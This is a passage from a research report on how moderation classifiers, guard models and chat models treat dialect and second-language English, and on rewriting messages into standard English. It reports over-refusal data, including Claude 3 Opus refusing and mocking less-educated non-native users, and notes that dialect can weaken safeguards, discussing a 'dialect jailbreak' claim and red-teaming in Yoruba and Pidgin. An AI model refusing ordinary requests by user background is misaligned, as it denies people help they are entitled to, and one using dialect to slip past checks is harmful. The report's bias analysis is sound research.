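The strongest case for rewriting comes from other languages, where researchers convert dialect into the standard variety so that software can process it. Dimakis, Pavlopoulos and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules*, did this for Greek proverbs. They applied 14 hand-written spelling rules, then had a language model complete the conversion, guided by three examples. Three Greek speakers rated how well the results preserved meaning, from 1 to 5.

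GPT-4o scored 4.62 with the rules and 4.26 without them. Llama 3.1-70B scored only 3.00 with the rules, so the choice of model may matter more than any refinement of the method. Even a capable model can reverse a meaning. In northern Greek dialects, the word for "the" sounds like the start of the standard word for "neither", and simple prompting turned "God and the neighbour" into "Neither God nor the neighbour". Dimakis and colleagues also found that models tended to treat dialect as informal and made the text too formal unless told not to. The raters were not native speakers of every dialect, so they may have missed subtler errors.

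In *ViDia2Std*, Ta, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested whether such a conversion helps the system that receives the converted text, which is closer to placement (b). They trained models to convert Vietnamese dialects to standard Vietnamese, then had six systems translate 600 dialect sentences into English with and without this step. In a separate example, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated a dialect sentence meaning "My wife doesn't know you" as "I don't know where you are", but got it right after the sentence was converted.

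Across the six systems, converting the dialect first made an unacceptable translation acceptable 583 times and an acceptable one unacceptable 252 times. An AI model judged the translations. The researchers reviewed the 252 losses and attributed 90 to inconsistent verdicts and only 44 to the conversion itself. They don't report reviewing the 583 gains, some of which may also be due to inconsistent verdicts.

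The conversion also raised the accuracy of a sentiment classifier from 51% to 62%. It corrected 265 labels and introduced 80 errors. For positive sentences, however, it introduced 28 errors and corrected only 12 labels, so accuracy can rise overall while falling for one kind of message. Ta and colleagues warn that their models sometimes "over-normalize" and remove cues to style and intention.

These results show that converting a dialect can improve understanding, and AAE speakers might benefit in the same way if a safety check or chat model reads standard English better. But the Vietnamese models were trained on more than 10,000 sentence pairs prepared by native speakers, and a general-purpose neutralizer might have no such training in a user's dialect. The benefit may also shrink as chat models improve, because a system that already understands a dialect has less to gain from conversion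 and can still be misled by conversion errors. Microsoft's translator, the weakest of the six, had four gains for every loss, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest, had fewer than two.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English AI systems should use. Respondents tended to favor standard English in formal settings such as email and were more open to AAE in casual ones, and many wanted to choose for themselves. The survey covered the text a system produces, not how it treats a user's own words. But a rewriter that works unseen before a safety check would not give users that choice.

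## Do moderation classifiers flag dialect and identity terms more often?

A rewriter's mistakes would matter less if the safety check misread dialect more often than the rewriter did. There is good evidence that older toxicity classifiers, which score posts and comments for rude or hateful language, give higher scores to AAE than to standard English. They also give higher scores to text containing identity terms, words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Black". There is less evidence on newer guard models, but it shows that they both flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones.

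### How annotators' judgments become false positives

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. Garg, Masud and colleagues explain in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, so researchers often collect training examples by searching for offensive keywords. If speakers of a dialect use one of those keywords casually, the search picks up many of their harmless posts.

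Annotators who do not know the dialect may then read these posts as hostile and label them offensive. As a result, the dialect's grammar and spelling appear unusually often in posts with that label. The classifier learns that these features predict the label, and it may give a higher score to any message that contains them, even a harmless one.

A threshold turns this difference in scores into a difference in false positive rates. Suppose dialect features add a fixed amount δ to a message's score, and the system flags every message that scores above τ. Then

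FPR_dialect(τ) = FPR_standard(τ − δ)

Dialect speakers get the false positive rate that standard English writers would get under a stricter threshold. In an invented example, the threshold τ is 0.50 and dialect raises each message's score by δ = 0.15. Of 1,000 harmless messages in standard English, 20 score above 0.50 and are flagged, a false positive rate of 2%. Another 60 score between 0.35 and 0.50. If the same people had written in dialect, those 60 would also have been flagged, and the rate would be 8%.

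The rate is four times as high because far more harmless messages score just below the threshold than above it. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would bring the rate for dialect speakers back to 2%, but the system would miss more harmful messages from everyone. Raising it only for dialect speakers would require the system to recognize the dialect reliably.

### What the tests on African American English found

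In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English (AAE) correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models they trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or if its author identified as African American.

The researchers also found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when made aware that it was in AAE. The tweet was the same, so the extra "offensive" labels must have come partly from how the annotators read it. Some annotators may also have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would make the labels milder without making them more accurate. Garg and colleagues warn that information about a speaker can instead trigger an annotator's prejudices.

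Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. To compare dialects, they drew repeated random samples from 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets, written by people whose wording was typical of Black or white neighborhoods in the United States. The table lists each dataset by its lead authors and omits the racism labels, which the classifiers rarely assigned.

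| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

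These are rates of flagging, not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. Black-aligned tweets also contained certain words more often. A form of the N-word that many AAE speakers use casually appeared in 2.25% of them and in 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and "b*tch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5% respectively.

Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. This check could reveal little about dialect for the Davidson and Founta datasets, because the classifiers gave nearly every tweet with either word a negative label, whichever group it came from.

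The word frequencies are more informative. The Founta classifier labelled about 29% of black-aligned tweets and 14% of white-aligned tweets abusive or hateful. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, the two words could explain only about 3 points of that 15-point gap. Other swear words probably explain some of the rest, and features of the dialect may too. The experiment cannot separate these effects, which matters for style neutralization because a rewriter could remove swearing without changing the dialect's grammar.

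More recently, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found a similar gap in toxic-bert, a classifier that is still publicly available. Its average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 tweets in AAE and 0.15 for 10,000 in standard English. Its average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high for AAE, though only 0.05.

Toxic-bert gave AAE tweets a median toxicity score of only about 0.05, and their higher average comes from a minority with high scores. Ghimire found that a larger share of AAE tweets crossed every threshold he tried, but he assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Some surely were abusive, so the true gap in false positives could be smaller or larger than he measured.

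### Identity terms and reclaimed words

The same kind of learning affects words that name a group. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tested classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, using artificial sentences that differed only in the identity term. According to Davidson and colleagues, Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, tended to give high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared disproportionately in the toxic training comments, often as an insult, and the model had overgeneralized.

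In an example from Ghimire, toxic-bert scored a sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman 0.68 and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" 0.90. A system with a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, cause even more errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews results from HateCheck, a 2021 set of short test sentences. HateCheck's creators tested four systems, two of them commercial, which correctly passed only about 18 to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The same systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because ordinary swearing is common in harmless training text, while reclaimed slurs are rare there.

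This problem can also affect whole styles of speech. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, who ran a toxicity scorer on tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. This is partly because of "mock impoliteness", a habit of trading playful insults that helps people in the community cope with real hostility. A toxicity scorer that processes one tweet at a time cannot identify who is insulting whom or why.

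Sabadin and colleagues then tested five open systems themselves, including three guard models released in 2025. They used HateCheck sentences and matching test suites in ten other languages. Each system had to pass harmless sentences that look like hate, such as a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it, and catch hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. In English, the results were:

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
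|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The larger Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller one, so the bias is not inherent to moderation. PolyGuard caught nearly all the hate but flagged most of the harmless sentences. The keyword list caught implicit hate largely through identity terms such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false positives. Removing those terms would reduce both the false positives and the amount of implicit hate it catches.

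The harmless sentences were written to be difficult, so these systems would flag far fewer ordinary messages. The guard models were also tested on detecting hate speech, although they were built to screen requests to a chat model. Two of the three authors founded a company that sells an alternative approach and the third advises it, though they did not test its product. The study shows that current guard models still react to surface wording, but it included no English dialects, so it does not measure a penalty for dialect.

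### When a classifier misses harm in dialect

A classifier that misreads dialect can also miss harm expressed in it. This leaves dialect speakers less protected from abuse and scams aimed at them and gives attackers a way past the classifier. The same system can both flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones, and a single combined score may hide both errors.

Such tests often report F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts the system catches. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) used F1 to test 16 disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects. They used grammatical rules to convert real and false news items from standard English into these dialects, which produced about 195,000 texts. For human-written items, most detectors trained only on standard English lost 1.4 to 3.6 F1 points after the conversion. One gained 11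 points, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between its original training data and the news articles.

This loss is small, but the type of error varied. On human-written items, these detectors missed more disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. Detectors trained on converted dialect instead erred mainly by over-flagging in 43 of the 50. Across the experiments, the conversion caused 31,189 errors, of which 27,020 were false positives and 4,169 were misses.

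In 81% of those false positives, the detector's confidence was above 95%. Dialect had moved these texts far past the threshold, unlike the 60 messages in the invented example, so the detector would still have flagged them at a slightly higher threshold.

No dialect speaker wrote these texts. The rules change grammar but not slang, tone or habits of conversation, and some results look odd, such as "Our democracys are" for "Our democracy is". Lucas and colleagues expect real dialect to cause larger losses because it differs from standard English in more ways. The losses could also be smaller, if some errors came from awkward sentences that no speaker would write. Detecting false news is also a different task from deciding whether to answer a request, so the study is better evidence that grammar alone can affect a classifier than of the size of the effect in a chat system.

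*RabakBench* comes closer to a chat system and uses real dialect. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which was built from comments on Singaporean web forums and from AI-generated messages that a person had checked for authenticity. It has 1,341 examples in Singlish, an English-based variety that mixes in Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The researchers tested 13 moderation systems on it.

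The published scores make dialect look more damaging to some systems than it was. The guard model WildGuard averaged 86 F1 points on standard English benchmarks and 47 on RabakBench, but the RabakBench figure is an average over four languages. WildGuard scored 79 on Singlish and failed mainly on Malay (39) and Tamil (2). DuoGuard did lose heavily on Singlish, scoring 42 compared with 75 on standard English benchmarks. RabakBench is also a harder test in other ways, since some of its examples come from a search for messages that existing systems misjudge.

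F1 is also a poor guide here to how often a system flags harmless Singlish, because 77% of the examples are unsafe. A system that flagged every message would score about 87, higher than the 82 that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored on Singlish.

However, a very low score must come mostly from missed unsafe examples. Perspective API scored 38 on Singlish, which means it missed at least 70% of the unsafe examples, given their share of the data. This is partly because it has no categories for sexual content or general misconduct, which RabakBench counts as unsafe.

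Chua and colleagues give no false positive rates, but they describe one example. Singlish speakers say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's train system) to express frustration. Human annotators recognized the exaggeration, but most of the systems flagged it as serious self-harm. Some people who write this may mean it literally, and a system that learned to ignore the phrase would miss them.

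A low false positive rate can be a sign that a guard model interprets a language poorly. Sabadin and colleagues tested Hindi sentences written in Latin letters, as people often type Hindi online. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language tested, but they also missed the most implicit hate in Hindi, between 40 and 77% of it. Judged by false positives alone, the models would have seemed to treat Hindi speakers best. A guard model that fails to interpret AAE slang could look fair for the same reason.

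### Could rewriting reduce these errors?

This evidence supports the best argument for style neutralization. If a classifier raises a message's score because of its dialect, rewriting the message in standard English removes the cause. In the invented example, a perfect rewriter would cut dialect speakers' false positive rate from 8% to 2%. An imperfect one could still help, as long as its mistakes caused new flags on fewer than 6% of their harmless messages. Errors like the one Deas and colleagues found, in which ChatGPT added a history of juvenile detention, would reduce the benefit, but they would have to be fairly common to cancel it.

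Rewriting might also help a classifier catch harm that it would otherwise miss. For example, a rewriter could replace "faded" with "high" where the word has that meaning, which would help a classifier that doesn't recognize the slang. This works only if the rewriter interprets the dialect more accurately than the classifier does. That is plausible when a large language model rewrites messages for a small classifier, but less so when both are versions of the same model.

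Researchers have also used translation to repair training data. They translated AAE tweets into standard English and changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier no longer considered the translation toxic. Training on the corrected labels weakened the association between AAE and toxicity, which suggests that standard wording can remove some of the bias. But the translations changed only the labels, and the new classifier still learned from tweets in their original dialect. A bad translation did little harm there because it added only one wrong label among thousands, but in a live system it could change the answer a person receives.

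Evidence on live messages is less direct. Wu and colleagues found that some AAE tweets received milder sentiment labels after translation. The classifier may have been reacting to the dialect, or the translations may have softened the tweets. If the translations softened them, rewriting would also make abusive messages look milder, so the classifier would produce fewer false positives but miss more abuse.

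The benefit is greatest in placement (a), where only the classifier receives the rewrite, so errors in the rewrite never reach the chat model. Placement (c) checks both versions. If one flag is enough to block a message, dialect speakers gain nothing from (c) because the classifier still flags the original.

Rewriting helps much less with identity terms. "I am a gay man" is already plain, unemotional standard English, so a rewriter that keeps the meaning must keep the word "gay", and the classifier will score the message as before. Removing the word can change the question. If a man asks whether being gay affects his eligibility to donate blood, a rewrite that asks only who can donate blood omits what he wanted to know. The same limit applies to other groups' names for themselves, including disability terms.

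The size of any benefit depends on how biased the classifier is. The clearest evidence of dialect bias comes from toxicity classifiers built for social media posts, which are meant to flag rudeness. A guard model mainly judges whether a request is for something dangerous, so casual grammar or a swear word should matter less. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found no consistent effect of register in guards for AI agents, but they did not test dialect.

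Designers can also reduce bias in the classifier itself, for example with adversarial training, which penalizes a model for relying on dialect. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) retrained an existing guard model on about 16,000 messages that reflect how people write in Taiwan. Its false positive rate was about 0.2%, compared with 3.9% for the strongest alternative they tested. Many of the harmless messages in their dataset had already received low toxicity scores from other tools, so they may have been easy to classify correctly. Still, the retrained model needs no rewriter, so users' messages stay unchanged.

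## Do chat models refuse dialect speakers more or less often?

A chat model may refuse a message that a moderation classifier has passed. Few researchers have measured whether dialect makes this more likely, and their results vary with the dialect and the model. In two studies, models refused AAE messages slightly more often than standard English ones, and in one of those studies they refused Singlish messages far less often. Several of the models refused almost nothing in any dialect.

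In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in a dialect brings refusals close to zero. But their figures suggest that refusals fell mostly because the dialect users in their test did not state their race.

### How the dialect test worked

Haq and Saldías gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion or politics, such as "Anarchism in Algeria mainly concerns the history of". The sentences came from BOLD, a dataset based on Wikipedia articles. The models had to respond in one sentence, and the researchers varied only the instruction before the unfinished text.

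Three of the instructions were in standard English and introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. The others gave no identity and were in standard English, AAE or Singlish. The AAE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The Wikipedia text was always in standard English.

To count refusals, the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "provide the full prompt". Two reviewers checked 504 replies and found that the search had flagged none wrongly and had missed two or three refusals. Qwen never refused, so the figures for refusals come from Gemma alone:

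| Instruction | Soft refusals | Open refusals | Share of 2,201 prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no identity | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| AAE, no identity | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Singlish, no identity | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Standard English, "Black" | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Standard English, "White" | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Standard English, "Singaporean" | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |

### Why refusals fell

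The claim that dialect acts as a jailbreak comes from comparing prompts in each dialect with prompts that state the matching identity. There were 637 refusals when the user said he was Black and 119 when the instruction was in AAE. But the AAE instruction both adds dialect and leaves out the identity statement.

The plain standard English instruction separates these two effects. Leaving out the statement while keeping standard English cut refusals from 637 to 100. Switching to AAE then raised them to 119, so dialect explains none of the drop. For Singlish, refusals fell from 414 to 18. Leaving out the statement accounts for 314 of that drop and switching to Singlish for the other 82.

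The statistical analysis has the same problem. Haq and Saldías treat plain standard English as the "implicit" version of the White user. In their main regression, the implicit condition is associated with about 98% lower odds of refusal, but this coefficient describes the White user, whose two instructions are both in standard English. It measures the effect of not stating an identity, not the effect of dialect.

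The fair comparison is between dialect and standard English prompts that don't state an identity. For AAE, refusal rates differ by less than one percentage point, which chance could explain. The difference for Singlish is too large to be chance, but the researchers used only one Singlish instruction. It asked for an "answer" where the others asked for a "response", so the wording may have mattered as much as the dialect.

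The researchers drafted the dialect instructions with the help of a language model and checked them against published descriptions of AAE and Singlish. No native speaker wrote the instructions, which were meant to give recognizable cues rather than reproduce natural speech. The AAE instruction as printed includes the words "hit with a me a quick", which look like a typing error and may have confused the model.

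### Refusals that ask for more information

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit. The rest were soft refusals, such as asking for the full prompt. Every prompt was an unfinished sentence, so Gemma may have given some of these replies because the text was incomplete rather than for safety reasons.

Haq and Saldías respond that the unfinished sentences were the same under every instruction, so real confusion should have been equally common. This argument is good for comparing the three stated identities, because those instructions differed by a single word, yet "Black" drew 637 refusals and "Singaporean" 414. It is weaker when only one of the instructions being compared includes a personal introduction, because an introduction may suggest that a fuller request will follow, which would make an unfinished sentence more confusing.

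Either way, the user did not get the sentence he asked for. A study that counted only open refusals would have found three for AAE and five for standard English, and would have missed nearly all the failures. The cause still matters for style neutralization, because a clearer rewrite could help if the model is confused, but would probably change little if the model is reacting to a word, such as "Black", that the rewrite keeps.

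Other evidence supports the idea that naming a group can cause refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how a member of a given social group would label a text, for example as offensive or not. Of the 15 groups, "Black" and "White" drew the most refusals. The prompts described an imagined third person rather than the user, which suggests that the word itself was enough to cause a refusal. Earlier researchers had also found more refusals when a user's biography said their English was poor.

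Refusal rates varied more by model than by group. When asked to judge offensiveness, the newest Llama and Qwen models tested refused at most 2% of prompts, while the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused 13%. Haq and Saldías measured refusals only in Gemma 3, a later model from the same family, so their figures may overstate the effect for other models.

### Do dialect users get harsher answers?

Haq and Saldías also argue that dialect users get less "sanitized" answers. They used a classifier to estimate how negatively each reply portrays people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Replies to AAE scored 0.006 higher than replies to plain standard English, and replies to Singlish scored 0.016 higher. Users would probably not notice differences this small.

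The examples do not strengthen the case. The researchers quote a blunt phrase about a former congressman's conviction as typical of replies to dialect, but their table lists it as a reply to plain standard English. In the same table, Gemma's reply to the Singlish instruction does not mention his legal troubles.

Replies to AAE were also about as similar in meaning to the Wikipedia text as replies to plain standard English were, and replies to Singlish were slightly more similar. So dialect in the instruction did little harm to the answers in this test.

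### A small gap in a rating task

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) took 2,019 real AAE tweets, each with a standard English version by a human annotator, and asked three models to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

Llama-3.1-8B declined to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the standard English ones. With about 2,000 tweets in each variety, a gap of this size is near the limit of what chance would plausibly produce. The other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model, almost never refused.

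When Llama refused, it usually wrote that it should not profile or judge individuals, which is a reasonable objection to rating someone's laziness from a tweet. The tweets were also text for the model to assess, whereas a chat user writes the request itself. The study therefore shows that dialect may slightly affect whether a model responds, but it doesn't show how often the model would refuse an AAE speaker who asks for help.

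The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. Refusals fell to 5.46% for AAE and 2.85% for standard English. The gap shrank slightly in percentage points, but the AAE rate was now almost twice the rate for standard English. A developer who looks only at the overall fall in refusals could miss that disparity.

The ratings matter for placement (c), in which the system checks both the original message and the rewrite. All three models rated the AAE tweets as less articulate than the standard versions, and the gaps mostly grew when the models rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. If a safety check compared an AAE message with its standard English rewrite in a single prompt, the original might look worse than it would alone. Scoring the two versions separately would avoid this, although nobody has tested whether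 the effect occurs with risk scores.

### How training could create a gap

A difference in refusal rates between dialects could begin in training. Developers often use a reward model, which scores a chat model's replies, to teach the chat model which kinds of reply people prefer. If the reward model scores a refusal above a helpful answer when the request is in AAE, the chat model may learn to refuse such requests.

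In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They converted both the prompts and the replies to AAE using rules for its grammar and pronunciation. A reward model was correct if it gave the better reply the higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average). The drop was statistically significant for 12.

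Their examples include errors in both directions:

- When a user asked in standard English where to euthanize a sick dog, one reward model preferred a supportive reply that suggested consulting a vet. In AAE, it preferred a flat refusal.
- When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, another reward model preferred a refusal. In AAE, it preferred a reply that gave a PIN.

Training on the first error could make a chat model refuse harmless requests in AAE, and training on the second could make it answer harmful ones. Mire and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show which error is more common.

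The link to real refusals is also indirect. In the accuracy test, both the requests and the replies were in AAE, while chat models usually reply in standard English. Some of the drop may therefore come from how the reward models scored AAE replies rather than how they handled AAE requests. AAE speakers who had validated the pronunciation rules rated the AAE text 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Some reward models preferred AAE written by people to the standard English version.

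### What is known about newer models?

Frontier models now refuse so few ordinary requests that dialect has little room to make a difference. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused only 0.4 to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. They refused 15 to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. A dialect gap would be easier to detect on harder prompts like these.

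A test would also have to count refusals caused by input classifiers. For Opus 5, an input classifier caused half of all refusals by blocking messages before they reached the model. Rewriting could affect the classifier and the model differently, so counting only the model's own refusals would miss any effect on the classifier.

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared English with Swahili, which is a separate language rather than a dialect. GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless English prompts that named social groups, but none of the Swahili versions. A Gemini model refused none in either language. In both the GPT-5.2 result and the Singlish one, the model refused less when the text was further from standard English. But none of these tests gave a frontier model the same request in both a dialect and standard English.

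Fewer refusals can also mean weaker protection. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the six older models it tested gave harmful answers more often in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin than in English. In Yoruba, models sometimes seemed safe only because they had not understood the request.

The same dialect can have opposite effects on different image-generator filters. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to convert image requests into five English dialects. The open filter NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English and 32.4% in African American English (AAE). OpenAI's moderation tool made almost no errors on harmless requests in standard English, but it caught 3.1 percentage points fewer harmful requests when they were in AAE.

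To check whether the filters were reacting to unusual spelling in general, Kim and colleagues added random typos that changed the text by a similar amount. The typos did not have the same effect as dialect. These filters screen descriptions of images rather than questions to a chat model, but the results are a reason not to assume that dialect always makes a system stricter or always more lenient.

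### What would rewriting change?

None of these researchers rewrote a dialect message before a chat model answered it, so we can only infer how style neutralization affects refusals. This applies mainly to placement (b), where the chat model receives only the rewrite.

If a rewriter converted dialect perfectly, the model should refuse the rewrites as often as it refuses standard English. A rewriter could also make the message worse by adding an identity label. The available figures suggest these changes:

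| Model and message | Refused in dialect | Expected after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AAE tweet to rate | 42% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-12B, AAE instruction | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Singlish instruction | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, AAE instruction, rewriter adds "Black" | 5.4% | Up to 28.9% |

Rewriting would remove a small gap for AAE, but it would cause more than five times as many refusals for Singlish, even if every rewrite were accurate. These would be false refusals, because all the prompts in the Singlish test were harmless. For harmful requests, more refusals would be an improvement, because they would restore protection that the dialect had weakened.

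The last row describes an error that a careless rewriter could make. If it turned an AAE message into a summary such as "A Black user asks how to request a day off", it would add a word that the user never wrote. Suppose the rewriter does this to a share *e* of AAE messages and converts the rest perfectly. With Gemma's figures, the overall refusal rate would be

(1 − *e*) × 4.5% + *e* × 28.9%

This is higher than the original 5.4% once *e* exceeds roughly 4%, so a rewriter that added a racial label to one message in twenty would leave AAE speakers with more refusals than no rewriter. The true threshold could be higher than 4%, because the statement in the experiment also gave the user's gender and job, which may have contributed to the refusals.

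Rewriting could have the opposite effect for a user who does state his race. If the rewriter dropped that statement, Gemma would probably refuse far less often, but it would also lose context it needs to answer some questions.

A rewriter may not be able to remove the statement anyway. Haq and Saldías put the identity in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They point out that a chat product with a memory feature might store a user's identity there after a single mention. A rewriter that handles only new messages would leave it in place, and the user could keep getting extra refusals without mentioning his race again.

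## What happens to people who write English as a second language?

Unlike most people writing in dialect, second-language writers usually aim for standard English, so a correction may help them. (This report treats established varieties such as Indian English, whose distinctive features rewriters often erase, as dialects.) Whether the correction is right depends on why the sentence departs from the standard.

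Some departures from standard English are stable habits carried over from a first language. A German speaker may write "I work here since three years. How much notice must I give?" because German uses the present tense for something that began in the past and continues. A rewriter that recognizes the pattern can safely change the first sentence to "I have worked here for three years", which is clearer.

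Other departures from standard English are one-off errors, and the rewriter has to guess what the writer meant. Someone who asks "Can I take this tablet in dinner?" could mean with dinner or crushed into it, and some tablets are unsafe to crush. If the rewriter picks the wrong meaning, the chat model also has no sign that the original question was ambiguous.

Traces of a writer's first language can persist even in polished English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models to identify scientific authors' first languages from their abstracts, choosing among eight options that included British and American English. On papers from before 2016, the better model was right 73% of the time. Japanese, Chinese and Korean authors, for example, whose languages have no articles, used "a" and "the" less often. The traces weakened when recent language models rewrote the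 abstracts.

### Refusals after a user's background is stated

The best-known evidence on refusals concerns users' stated backgrounds. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies that varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions.

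| Model | Refused with no biography | Refused for less educated non-native users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Only Claude refused these users more often. In one refusal, it told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Of Claude's refusals to less educated users that the researchers read, 44% contained condescending or mocking language.

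The biography stated the trait, but the questions were in standard English, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude would have treated a question with learner errors. The 11% figure also combines limited education with non-native English, so language may explain only part of the increase. The researchers generated most of these biographies with a language model and warn that the results may be exaggerated because the biographies are caricatures.

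All three models are now old, and there appears to be no replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is a persona study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, but none of its 15 personas concerned language. Refusals depended on the task as well as the model: when the prompt included a persona, the models refused on average 15% of requests to rate offensiveness and 1.4% of logic questions. The researchers suspect that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, so the Claude 3 Opus result is weak evidence about current models.

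### Is it the label or the writing?

In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) had 124 native and non-native English speakers write more than 12,000 prompts, then compared how well five models answered them. On questions with one correct answer, the models were at most about one percentage point less accurate for non-native writers. GPT-4o, for example, scored 94% for native writers and 93% for non-native writers.

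The researchers then told the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, sometimes giving the wrong label. These are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Writer | No label | Labelled native | Labelled non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 87% | 88% | 63% |
| Non-native | 87% | 87% | 63% |

The label explains almost all of the drop. Sonnet answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, perhaps because the instruction seemed to call for another language. The other four models lost at most 2 points when non-native writers had the correct label.

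As with statements of race, a rewriter could leave such a label in the system prompt or add one itself.

When writers weren't labeled as native or non-native, differences between the two groups were small and sometimes favored non-native writers. GPT-4o inferred the correct rating from 84% of non-native writers' product reviews and 77% of native writers'. The models tended to interpret native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended.

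However, most of the participants had advanced English, and the researchers discarded prompts whose writers had misunderstood the task. The gap could be larger for beginners.

### What learner errors do to answers

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested less fluent English by inserting artificial errors into standard test questions. The errors were in determiners (words such as "a" and "this"), prepositions, verbs and spelling, all of which are common in learners' writing. Learners typically make errors in 10 to 20% of their words. At those rates, five open models scored between 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

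The errors did more damage when a gender stereotype pointed to the wrong answer. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", the word "him" refers to the housekeeper. Mistral Small 3.2 got this right in all ten attempts. After the researchers added errors, it chose the carpenter in eight of ten, and one of its explanations was that housekeepers are typically female. The same errors did not lead to wrong answers when the pronoun was "her".

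The table shows the average loss of accuracy on such sentences, with errors in about 30% of the words:

| Error type | Stereotype points to the right answer | Stereotype points to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Spelling | 2.4 points | 6.8 points |
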